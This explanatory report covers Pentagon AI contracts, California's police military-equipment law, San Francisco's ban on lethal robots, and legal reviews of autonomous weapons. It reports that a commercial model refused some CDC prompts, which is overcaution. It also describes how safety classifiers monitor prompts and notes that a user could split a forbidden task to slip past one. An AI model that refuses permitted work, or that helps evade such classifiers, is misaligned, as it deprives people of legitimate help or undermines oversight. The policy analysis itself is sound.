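The weapons clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for the "Department policy" that decides when a human must be in control. The full contract may be clearer.

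On 2 March, after the announcement, the two sides strengthened the surveillance clause to rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This addresses part of Amodei's concern, since buying data is one way to watch people without a warrant. Because the clause uses the word "intentionally", it could still allow an analyst to collect data on Americans while looking for someone else. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

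OpenAI's technical safeguards matter more than the wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. A drone that loses its radio link therefore cannot keep using an OpenAI model. This is a real obstacle to one kind of autonomous weapon, but it does little to limit targeting. A model in a distant data centre can still rank a list of launch sites, and a drone with a working link could in principle take its orders from there.

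OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests or answers. Suppose officers send 10 million prompts a month and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 336 hours a month, or the work of about two full-time staff. A company could therefore check every alarm, provided its staff may see the prompts.

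A classifier cannot reliably determine the purpose of a request from its wording. A request to rank ten villages by distance from an airfield could come from someone planning to deliver water or someone planning an attack. An officer who knew about the classifier could also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.

OpenAI's arrangement casts some doubt on the case against Anthropic. Michael's memo warned that a vendor could change or disable an AI system in the middle of a war, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update them while the Pentagon is using the system. That is closer to the power Michael feared, but the Pentagon still signed. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI with that power, or control over the software was never its main objection to Anthropic. OpenAI told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain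 risk, and asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to every company.

### The contracts released to The Intercept

Most public information about these agreements comes from the companies that signed them, but the news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the July 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, many of them heavily censored.

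The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" or help with military decisions, for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in war at Cambridge, told Biddle that the agreements showed engineers working closely with the military on surveillance and targeting systems. The documents show that the companies agreed to build more than an office assistant, but not how anyone used the prototypes.

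*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides for "Mission Models", designed for national security and having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this version was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

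It is unclear whether the released page comes from the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, nothing in the release was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, he told the reporters to disregard that confirmation, and days later he said the text was not final. OpenAI and the government have both made specific denials that the real contract would disprove if they were false, and the government has promised to release it. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect what the page contains. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

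That request may have a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A bomb-disposal officer asking how a fuse works might also be refused. But a model that seldom refuses bomb technicians will also seldom refuse someone choosing where to put a bomb, unless a classifier or a colleague can tell the two users apart. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none.

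The contract for OpenAI's classified work, signed on 27 February, also has a section on Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published extracts against it. The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

### The argument against a vendor's veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but Amodei was not elected. If a government lawfully decides to use a tool to defend the country, it is hard to say why the toolmaker's conscience should prevail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier's control over how the military uses its product. He thinks a company may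 criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military needs to be able to rely on a supplier whose product its missions depend on.

This reliance has practical as well as constitutional reasons. Eight companies now supply AI for classified work. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer combining their products would have to know and interpret all eight. "Lethal autonomous warfare" plainly covers a drone that hunts soldiers by itself, but it is unclear whether it covers the imaginary air base's interceptors, which launch without approval against a raid and could hit a truck with a driver in it. Having to settle such questions could slow down a defence, even if the limit was written to prevent attacks.

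People who support Anthropic's limits might object to another company's. A vendor might refuse to let its software help an ally under invasion, for example, or add a restriction after a change of owner. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, also worries that private companies have been given power over decisions in war that properly belong to the state, whether they use that power to recommend targets or to restrain the military.

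The usual reply is that declining a sale is not a veto, because the government remained free to buy from others. It signed with OpenAI within hours of the deadline. Anthropic never claimed authority over operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems and departed from it by resorting to threats.

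That reply is stronger when the product is easy to replace. Claude was already built into contractors' systems, including one that planned strikes, and Hegseth had called its abilities exquisite. By the calculation for the army and its seller, a use limit binds a reluctant buyer only when losing the product would hurt the buyer, which is also when the limit most resembles a veto. If a vendor's limits cause no trouble for anyone, the government can probably do without its product.

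### The argument that the law lags behind

Amodei's best argument concerns surveillance. Many legal limits on watching people were written on the assumption that it takes effort. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of where people have been and what they have bought, and an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile. A thousand analysts working 250 days a year could profile 250,000 people a year, and would need about 1,360 years to cover 340 million Americans. If a model could write the same profile for ten cents, profiling all of them would cost $34 million. The numbers are invented, but the second programme would need no change in the law, because buying the records and writing the profiles would be as lawful as before.

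In such a case "all lawful uses" permits something that Congress never considered. Officials answer that Congress should consider it now, and in principle they are right. But legislation takes years, while AI models change every few months, and a contract can set limits in the meantime. A contract can also be more precise than a general principle, as the March amendment on purchased data was. Amodei's point about autonomous weapons is instead about reliability. A manufacturer knows how its product fails, and its warning not to rely on the product for a task resembles an aircraft maker's speed limit.

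Another difficulty is that the government's own lawyers usually decide what "lawful" means, at least at first. People an agency watches in secret do not know they have anything to challenge. At the hearing in California, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. A company that signs an "all lawful uses" clause agrees to accept the government's reading of the law until a court or Congress corrects it.

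Contracts are still a poor substitute for a law. A limit in one company's contract protects people only until the agency changes supplier, and Anthropic's did not cover the Pentagon's use of other models. The public usually cannot read such limits, and the parties can change them without telling anyone. OpenAI tightened its agreement in three days and could in principle loosen it just as quickly.

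Congress could settle much of this by banning a use or requiring the Pentagon to publish its terms, but in April it was not close to doing either. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about the agreements it had announced on 1 May with the eight companies now on its classified networks. She complained that it had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on misuse (Warren (2026)). She asked which limits the companies had agreed to, as she considered whether the law needs a new limit on military AI.

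## Public votes and reporting rules for police equipment

Since 2022, a California law has required police forces to list the "military equipment" they own, say what they may use it for and ask an elected body to approve it. Residents should be able to read on a website what their local police may do with robots, whereas Senator Warren had to write to the Pentagon to ask what limits applied to its AI models. San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, came close to giving the police written permission to kill with a robot, but then banned such use.

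### How Assembly Bill 481 works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), or AB 481, was one of the police reforms that followed the George Floyd protests of 2020. It covers drones, ground robots, armoured vehicles, explosive breaching tools, tear gas, projectile launchers and some rifles, regardless of where a department got them. The law's term for these items, "military equipment", is misleading because the list includes a small camera robot that an officer can throw through a window.

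A department starts by counting its equipment and drafting a policy. For each type, the policy gives the quantity, cost, authorised uses, legal rules and training, and explains how the public can complain. The department posts the draft at least 30 days before a public hearing, and then the city council or other governing body votes. Members may approve the policy only if they find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy protects people's rights, that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective, and that past use followed the rules.

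Each year after that, the department reports how it used the equipment, what complaints and violations it recorded, what it spent and what it plans to buy. It must hold a public meeting within 30 days of the report, and the elected body votes on whether to renew its approval. Departments that already owned such equipment had to begin this process by 1 May 2022. Any department without an approved policy 180 days later had to stop using the equipment until it had one.

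Police also need a vote before using equipment they already own "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) summarises the law. Robert Work's memo on Project Maven did not require a review of such changes. At the imaginary air base, the police rule would have required a vote before an interceptor hit the first truck, and another before the border brigade borrowed forty interceptors.

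Enforcement is weak. *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (Sacramento Office of the City Auditor, 2025) found no penalty for a late or missing report. The only sanction is for the elected body to withhold its approval. By May 2025, no California court had ruled on a violation.

### The San Francisco votes

The San Francisco Police Department had 17 ground robots in 2022, of which 12 worked. It got the oldest before 2010 and the newest in 2017, according to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. Police officials said that none of the robots had ever delivered an explosive.

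The draft policy nevertheless let police use a robot for deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available". That phrase compares a danger with a weapon, so it is hard to see how an officer would apply it. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors replaced it with a clearer test. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would fail, and only three senior officers could give the order. The supervisors then passed the policy 8 to 3.

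Police chief William Scott described the robots as a last resort in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The following Monday, more than 100 people protested at City Hall. A press release from opponents, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, mentions doubts that the first vote met the state's transparency rules.

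Accounts of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' decision on 6 December differ because the board voted several times that day (*Meeting Minutes*, 2022). Crowe (2022), in *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force*, reported a unanimous vote for a temporary ban, while others reported a split vote.

| Date | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Pass the policy, with robots as a last-resort deadly force option | 8–3 |
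| 6 December | Strike the conditions added on 29 November | 6–5, then rescinded 11–0 |
| 6 December | Strike the permission and ban deadly force by robot | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Pass the whole policy, including the ban | 11–0 |
| 6 December | Send a separate copy, on robots only, to committee | 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage | 10–1 |

The board adopted the ban by 8 votes to 3 and unanimously approved the whole equipment policy that contained it. Five of the eight supervisors who had voted for the policy in November voted for the ban. The ban had no expiry date, but members could reopen the question through the copy sent to committee.

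The rescinded vote looks like a drafting mistake. Supervisor Aaron Peskin's first motion struck the conditions without adding a prohibition. Read literally, it would have restored the police department's original wording. Two firm opponents of lethal robots, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton, voted against it. Peskin's second motion added the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

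The police never had permission to use armed robots that can kill. The board passed the November 2022 text only on its first reading, and an ordinance needs a final vote before it can take effect. 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) wrongly reports that the 2022 vote gave police this right.

### Silence, permission and a ban

San Francisco had owned robots strong enough to carry an explosive charge for more than a decade, and state law had not required its supervisors to decide whether police could kill with one. The lack of a decision did not prohibit it, so police could have tried to rely on the general law of deadly force, as Dallas police did in 2016. AB 481 made the department put its intentions in writing, so the public learned of the possibility before San Francisco police had killed anyone this way.

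The same law gave San Francisco's police a reason to ask for permission to kill with robots. Once a policy is in force, any use it leaves out is forbidden until the elected body votes again, so a careful department will list everything it might want to do, including things it has never done. Without the protests, San Francisco's police might well have ended 2022 with that permission in writing, which they did not have before the reform.

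Written permission could still have been safer than no written rule. The November text required a senior officer's approval and some thought about alternatives, while no special rule had required either in Dallas. But a board's approval can also make a practice seem normal, as Volokh's is-ought heuristic predicts. The San Francisco case can't show which effect would have been stronger, because the permission never came into force.

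The robot ban was an unusual outcome even in San Francisco. The San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023) lists 11 public hearings and more than 43 recommendations between May and December 2022. They led to two substantive changes, the robot ban and new limits on a device that projects very loud sound.

### San Francisco since the ban

The policy that the San Francisco Police Department was posting in 2026 still contained the ban. The first annual report appeared in June 2024, about five months late, after Supervisor Dean Preston had formally demanded it. The department explained in its *2023 AB 481 Annual Report* (2024), which summarizes its community meetings, that it had no compliance unit and had relied mainly on one lieutenant from a squad that serves high-risk warrants in the middle of the night.

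That year's report recorded 48 uses of the throwable camera robots and two uses of a large bomb robot. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recorded seven uses of the throwable robots, and the other robots were used only in training. Drones may have taken over some of the robots' work, since the department now owns 27 of a model it describes as mainly for indoor use. The report lists each kind of equipment separately, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

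The San Francisco Police Department acquired six drones on 1 May 2024 but sent the board a drone policy only in June. Its *Inquiry regarding Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2023 Annual Report* (2024), a letter to Preston, lists the drones. In the same letter, the department said it understood that it needed an approved policy before acquiring a new category of equipment. It argued that voters had approved drones in a ballot measure, Proposition E, and that this satisfied the public's right to take part. A citywide vote is public, but voting for drones in general is different from approving a list of what police may do with each kind.

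The board later approved a drone policy. The department deployed drones about 1,122 times in the first eight months of 2025, or 140 times a month, and had 98 drones by January 2026. According to the report, the department has no weaponised aircraft or vehicles, so the rapid growth on record is in surveillance.

Parts of the 2025 report look copied from earlier documents. It says that submachine guns "were not used in 2024", and it lists the robots' yearly maintenance cost as $1,445, the same figure as in the original policy. According to a San Francisco Police Department presentation, nobody offered feedback at either community meeting. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved the report 11 to 0 in *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026), and the previous year's report also received 11 votes (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025).

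### Compliance across California

Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, searched the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Both researchers work for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns on the issue. Seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, 23 of the 108 agencies, had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. The paper's footnote lists nine sheriffs, but two of them are also on its list of sheriffs with no 2022 report, so seven is probably right.

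The standard is strict, because a department whose policy was approved late in 2022 had a year to produce its first report and might lawfully have none for 2022. Counting the 18 agencies whose main gap was 2022 would bring the total to about 40. But at least twelve agencies had posted no report at all, and the California Highway Patrol had not posted a policy.

Posting every document also doesn't show that a department's reports are good. Los Angeles police are among the 16 departments that posted everything, but the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that they did not track grenades and tear gas effectively or detail when, why and how officers used their equipment. Santa Ana is also among the 16, but LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law* reports that its police published two years of reports late and that a commander admitted the mistake to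 residents.

Sacramento's auditor judged the police compliant and better than many of their peers, but Lindsay-Poland and Tu could not find the department's 2022 report on its website. The auditor also found that weak, decentralised records made it hard to tell how much equipment the department owned, which limits how accurate its annual reports can be.

The largest gap in AB 481 is in its definition of military equipment, which exempts standard-issue weapons. The American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025) describes agencies that leave out assault rifles. The group also says that dozens of sheriffs fail to report thousands of them (*AFSC Report and Call for AB 481 Compliance*). If departments can decide which weapons are standard, they can avoid the law by issuing a weapon to more officers.

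Reporters have done much of the enforcement. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, contacted all 148 public college campuses in the state. The president of Compton College said he first heard of the law from this inquiry, though campus police had been issuing semi-automatic rifles to patrol officers for over seven years. The college adopted a policy within about two months. Police at San Jose State University had 33 tear gas grenades and a submachine gun that their governing board had not authorised, and said they would destroy them. Huss (2026) found in *California K-12 schools with military-style rifles don't always disclose them* that nine of 21 school district police forces had bought such equipment, and that five had disclosed no inventory this year.

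These reviews mostly count documents, so they don't show how often elected bodies refuse requests. In a few clear cases, a proposed use or purchase did not go ahead. Sacramento's police dropped the use of a sound device to emit a warning tone after a campaigner objected and a council committee sent the draft back. Students at Mt. San Antonio College protested a plan to buy AR-15 rifles, and by June 2026 the college still had none, though discussion continued.

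The yearly meeting can also help a department get more equipment. Local News Matters reported that Oakland's police used theirs to argue for drones as a way to deal with staff shortages. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 236-26* (2026) both accepted the sheriff's annual report and approved a request for additional equipment.

### City surveillance ordinances

Some cities have similar rules for surveillance technology. One chapter of San Francisco's city code requires the board's approval for such technology and for new uses of it. A police robot with a camera or microphone falls under both that chapter and AB 481.

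San Diego's TRUST Ordinance requires a yearly report and has a privacy board review the police department's policies. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* (2026), continued work with that board led to stricter rules for automatic licence-plate readers. The department's full *2025 Annual Surveillance Report* gives details that AB 481 reports often lack, such as that the air unit kept 441 videos as possible evidence and shared 88 of them with outside agencies. San Francisco requires another report twice a year on when police watched private cameras live, with crime figures from the months before and after (San Francisco Police Department's *Q3/Q4 2025, Bi-annual Report* (2026)).

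The departments wrote these accounts themselves, so they are weaker evidence of compliance than an outside audit. According to San Diego's report, no one improperly shared the air unit's videos, but an agency that had done so might not know or might not say. LAist's *9 out of 10 UC campus police departments fail to comply*, an outside check on a different reporting law, also suggests caution. That state law requires police to document their use of crowd-control weapons at protests.

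Surveillance ordinances are also narrower, covering what data police collect and who sees it. A city might closely examine a Predator drone's camera under such an ordinance and have no reason to discuss its missile.

### Police objections

The police have good reason to complain about the work involved in reporting. Santa Ana's commander said legislators had given departments new duties without explaining how to carry them out. He had seen reports as short as a few pages and as long as 65, and chose a length in between because he doubted anyone would read the longest. San Francisco's department called the reports an unfunded mandate. A standard form and some money for clerks would resolve most of these complaints.

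A second objection is that the rules cause delay. San Francisco took seven months to approve a policy for equipment it already owned. A month's notice and a hearing are a small burden for a new purchase unless the threat is urgent, but they are useless during a siege, when the police may have twenty minutes.

After the reversal, Scott objected that police could not have their options limited in a worst-case emergency, as Symon (2022) reported. The usual reply is that a city should discuss rare emergencies in advance, because nobody can hold a hearing during one. The November text provided for them, and would have let police kill with a robot within minutes with a senior officer's approval. The law therefore allowed a provision for emergencies, and the supervisors chose not to keep it.

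Whether they chose well depends partly on how often police would need to kill with a robot. Using the larger estimate of the national fleet, the Dallas killing amounts to one in about 44,000 robot-years. At that rate, twelve working robots would kill someone about once in 3,700 years. The estimate rests on a single event, but it suggests that the ban will seldom matter. A police chief could fairly answer that the one occasion might be a massacre, for which the ban makes no exception. The ban also leaves other lethal weapons available. In 2025 San Francisco police killed a suspect with an automatic rifle that the same policy authorises.

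### New uses that never reach a vote

Public votes and reporting rules have the least control over equipment that police already have and whose uses have been approved in broad terms. San Francisco's robots may be used in "critical incidents" and "exigent circumstances", which could describe almost any siege. Without the sentence banning deadly force, a department could argue that its policy allowed a killing like the one in Dallas.

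The American Friends Service Committee's *Equipped for war* (2022) found that many early policies listed who could use the equipment but not what they could use it for. An officer on such a list could use a robot in a new way without obviously breaking the policy.

The ban would probably still let police send a robot to blast open an occupied house, as long as they did not mean to kill anyone. San Francisco's bomb squad has two "pan disrupters", steel tubes that use a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspicious package and break it open, and officers can mount them on a robot. The policy lists them with explosive breaching tools and authorises that whole group for encounters with barricaded suspects. In Dixmont, police who meant only to open a wall brought down the whole house with a man inside.

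| Change | Does AB 481 require a vote first? | How outsiders might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Police buy a new kind of robot | Yes | The draft policy |
| Officers attach an approved explosive to an approved robot during a siege | Yes, unless the policy already covers it | News of the incident, or the next annual report |
| Police make a rifle standard issue | Probably not | The rifle drops out of the reports |
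| Another police force brings its own equipment to a joint operation | Yes | Someone recognises it |

Practice may differ from the table's last row. When asked at a forum at the University of California, Davis, a police captain said that other forces could bring unauthorised equipment to campus.

Since January 2025, California's *Government Code* has defined a "type" of equipment as items with the same manufacturer's model number. Departments can no longer group different models together, but a robot keeps its model number whatever an officer attaches to it. Summaries of how equipment was used can also be uninformative. According to San Francisco's 2023 report, police sent the large bomb robot on a warrant service "to render a residence safe to enter". 48 Hills asked the department what the robot had done there but had received no answer when it published the story.

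## Legal and safety reviews of military weapons

California's police inventories list a robot under the same model number whatever an officer attaches to it. Armed forces have stricter rules, at least on paper, about adding a weapon to a machine. Most governments have promised by treaty to check whether each new weapon is lawful, and the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve some weapons that choose their own targets. How much these reviews can limit the drift from protection to attack depends on what triggers them. Buying a weapon usually triggers a review and modifying one often does, but putting an unchanged system to a new use may not.

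### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, which is rare in this body of law. The treaty lets each state decide who carries out the review and what evidence they need.

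In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the article broadly. It says a state should review any weapon that is new to its own forces, even if other armies have had it for decades, as well as any weapon it buys off the shelf and any existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". The review should also cover how soldiers will use the weapon under their doctrine and rules of engagement, so new instructions for an unchanged weapon could call for a review too.

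But reviewers have to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. That limit is sensible, but it means a review can miss gradual changes in how a weapon is used. When the imaginary air base bought its interceptor, nobody expected it to hit trucks. Lawyers would have approved it as a weapon for ramming drones, and they would have learned of the trucks only if someone had sent it back for another review.

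The review also covers only legality. Poison fails it, as does a weapon that nobody can aim at a military target. A precise missile on a drone passes easily, whether or not arming the drone is wise. Reviewers have more influence when they attach conditions to an approval, and the ICRC advises them to do this and to write the conditions into the rules of engagement. Under a condition such as "only against drones in flight", the base's commander could not have attacked anything else without noticing that he was breaking a rule.

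### How many states do this

The ICRC (2016) knew of between 15 and 20 states that ran their own reviews, including the United States, which has not ratified the protocol. At the time, 174 states had ratified it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also put the number of states running reviews below 20. In the Asia-Pacific region, only Australia and New Zealand were on record as running them, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). The number may have grown since these counts, because Australia has hosted several meetings at which governments compared their practice.

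Many of the other states rely on the manufacturer's information and on reviews by other countries. This is a reasonable way to save effort on a finished missile, but it works badly when the buyer changes the system after delivery, as Ukraine's army does when it arms its ground robots.

Ukraine is the hardest case, because workshops near the front alter drones constantly and a ministry lawyer could not examine each one. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* describes an April 2026 meeting in Kyiv where the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together to discuss how legal review could work under these conditions. Reviewing combinations of drones and munitions in advance might work. A lawyer could approve three types of grenade for one class of drone, and a workshop would need a new opinion only if it wanted to use a fourth. A bomb that one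 squad improvised on one night would still escape review, because it is hard to say that the state has "adopted" it. The state has adopted the bomb once other squads copy it and headquarters supplies the parts.

### Whether analysis software counts

On a narrow reading, a program that labels objects in video is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare, because it applies no force and a person decides what to do with the labels. The ICRC's reading covers weapons "in the widest sense" and how armed forces use them. An army that lets software propose targets has changed how it uses its bombs, so under the ICRC's reading it has a new method to review.

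If affecting where bombs fall were enough to require legal review, maps, binoculars and a staff officer's spreadsheet would need it too. One answer is to start the review when a system's output has no use except attack. Maven reached that point when it went from labelling objects to nominating targets. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on cyber operations, where lawyers have already had to decide which code to treat as a weapon and when code that keeps changing needs another review.

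The main question in reviewing a missile is whether it lands where the crew aimed it. A reviewer of software that nominates targets would have to ask unfamiliar questions, such as how often it mistakes a farmer's truck for a launcher in the terrain where the army will use it, and how old the records behind each nomination are. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that they have turned the battlefield into a testing ground. A reviewer who cannot get reliable error rates can still impose conditions, such as a fresh check of any site whose record is more than a year old.

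### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updates a 2012 rule, adds a senior review to the ordinary tests and legal checks for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before operational use, it needs approval again from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

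The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines, systems that are not weapons, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser. Some other weapons must follow its testing rules but are exempt from the senior review. The largest group of these is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

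A defensive weapon that selects its own targets can also skip the senior review if it intercepts sudden or massed attacks on a base or a crewed vehicle, it fires at equipment, and an operator can stop it.

Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one requires the senior review, as does changing the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets of an approved autonomous weapon so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Commanders need approval to use an exempt system outside its exemption. Before an autonomous weapon goes into use, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, its data and its use.

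If the air base had been American, its interceptors would have been exempt from the directive's senior review while they chased drones and an operator could cancel. After the update added "launch vehicle", the interceptors would have begun choosing trucks across the border. That is hard to describe as intercepting an attack, so the review would most likely have applied. The interceptors also entered offensive use at that point. But if an operator had chosen each truck, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous and the review would not have applied, although the driver would still have been killed. The review depends on who selects the target, so a move from defence to attack does not trigger it if a person is in charge.

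Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that could act autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous because of policy alone. A setting or an instruction can then be all that exempts them from the senior review.

### Orders to go faster

The January 2026 memo in which Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms set out the Pentagon's new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The department also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute, and orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

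The public text does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive it. The board may also be able to waive the American legal review, which rests on other Pentagon directives, though no board can waive the law of war itself. Directive 3000.09 itself lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver issued under the directive, but it is unclear whether this would cover a waiver from the new board.

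The strategy also requires that the latest AI models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Suppose a vendor releases a model every two months, and carefully testing one inside a weapon takes 90 days. Testing a year's six releases would take 540 days, so the Pentagon would have to run tests in parallel, shorten them or skip some releases. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a strong argument for a base under nightly drone raids, since an interceptor that arrives late protects nobody. It is weaker for a tool that nominates targets, because a hasty approval shifts the risk onto people living near the targets.

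On 5 June President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordering a review of it every year after that. He complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents, but also called for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can control. A yearly review could help with drift by making someone compare the rule with current practice. It could also loosen the limits a little each year if each revision starts from the last one.

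A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

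The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available version. No waiver from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public either, but the notices go to Congress, so outsiders might never hear of one. Approval has become faster for at least one kind of protective weapon, those that destroy drones. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the Pentagon's long process for buying and fielding them, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

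### Two modifications

An army might fit a missile to its camera drone, and its officers might start using the labels from a video-labelling program to nominate targets. The table also shows a further step for both systems, in which no person selects the target.

| Change | Article 36, on the ICRC's reading | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| The army buys a camera drone | Probably does not start | Does not start, as the drone is unarmed |
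| It adds a missile that a crew aims | Starts | Does not start, as a person selects the target |
| Software lets the drone choose its own targets | Starts again | Starts, before development and before use |
| A program labels vehicles in the drone's video | Probably does not start | Does not start, as the program is not a weapon |
| Officers use the labels to nominate targets | Open to dispute | Does not start while a person selects each target |
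| The program sends targets straight to a weapon | Starts | Starts |

Adding a missile to a drone ought to start a legal review in any state that accepts the ICRC's guide, even if lawyers have already cleared the missile for helicopters. The guide requires reviewers to assess a weapon together with how the army will use it. Reviewers would almost certainly approve the armed drone. If the crew guides the missile with a laser, as Predator crews did, Directive 3000.09 does not cover the missile.

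Nothing reliably triggers either review for the labelling program, because nobody modified the code. The directive exempts software that cues and prioritises targets, as long as an operator selects the targets. It sets no minimum time for that selection, so a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator approves a target in five seconds. However, the directive's broader demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment" might rule out such a quick approval.

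*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that runs the process from detection to strike as a weapon system itself. The directive would then cover the program, and testers would examine it. Officers would probably complain that any update to a map layer now needed a weapons test, so the rule would have to specify which updates require one.

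### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has strict rules for high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to a system "with or without modification". The Act therefore governs a program that a company sells for spotting lost hikers from the air, but not an army's use of the same program to look for soldiers.

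The Act covers police forces unless they are acting for national security, and it also covers military systems moved to policing or civilian work. Military and national security uses are exempt because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and because the legislators thought the law of war a better framework for weapons. Every member state has ratified Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 is supposed to apply where the Act does not. SIPRI's comparison of review procedures in nine states included only four of the 27 members (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden), though others may well review their weapons too.

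### The talks in Geneva

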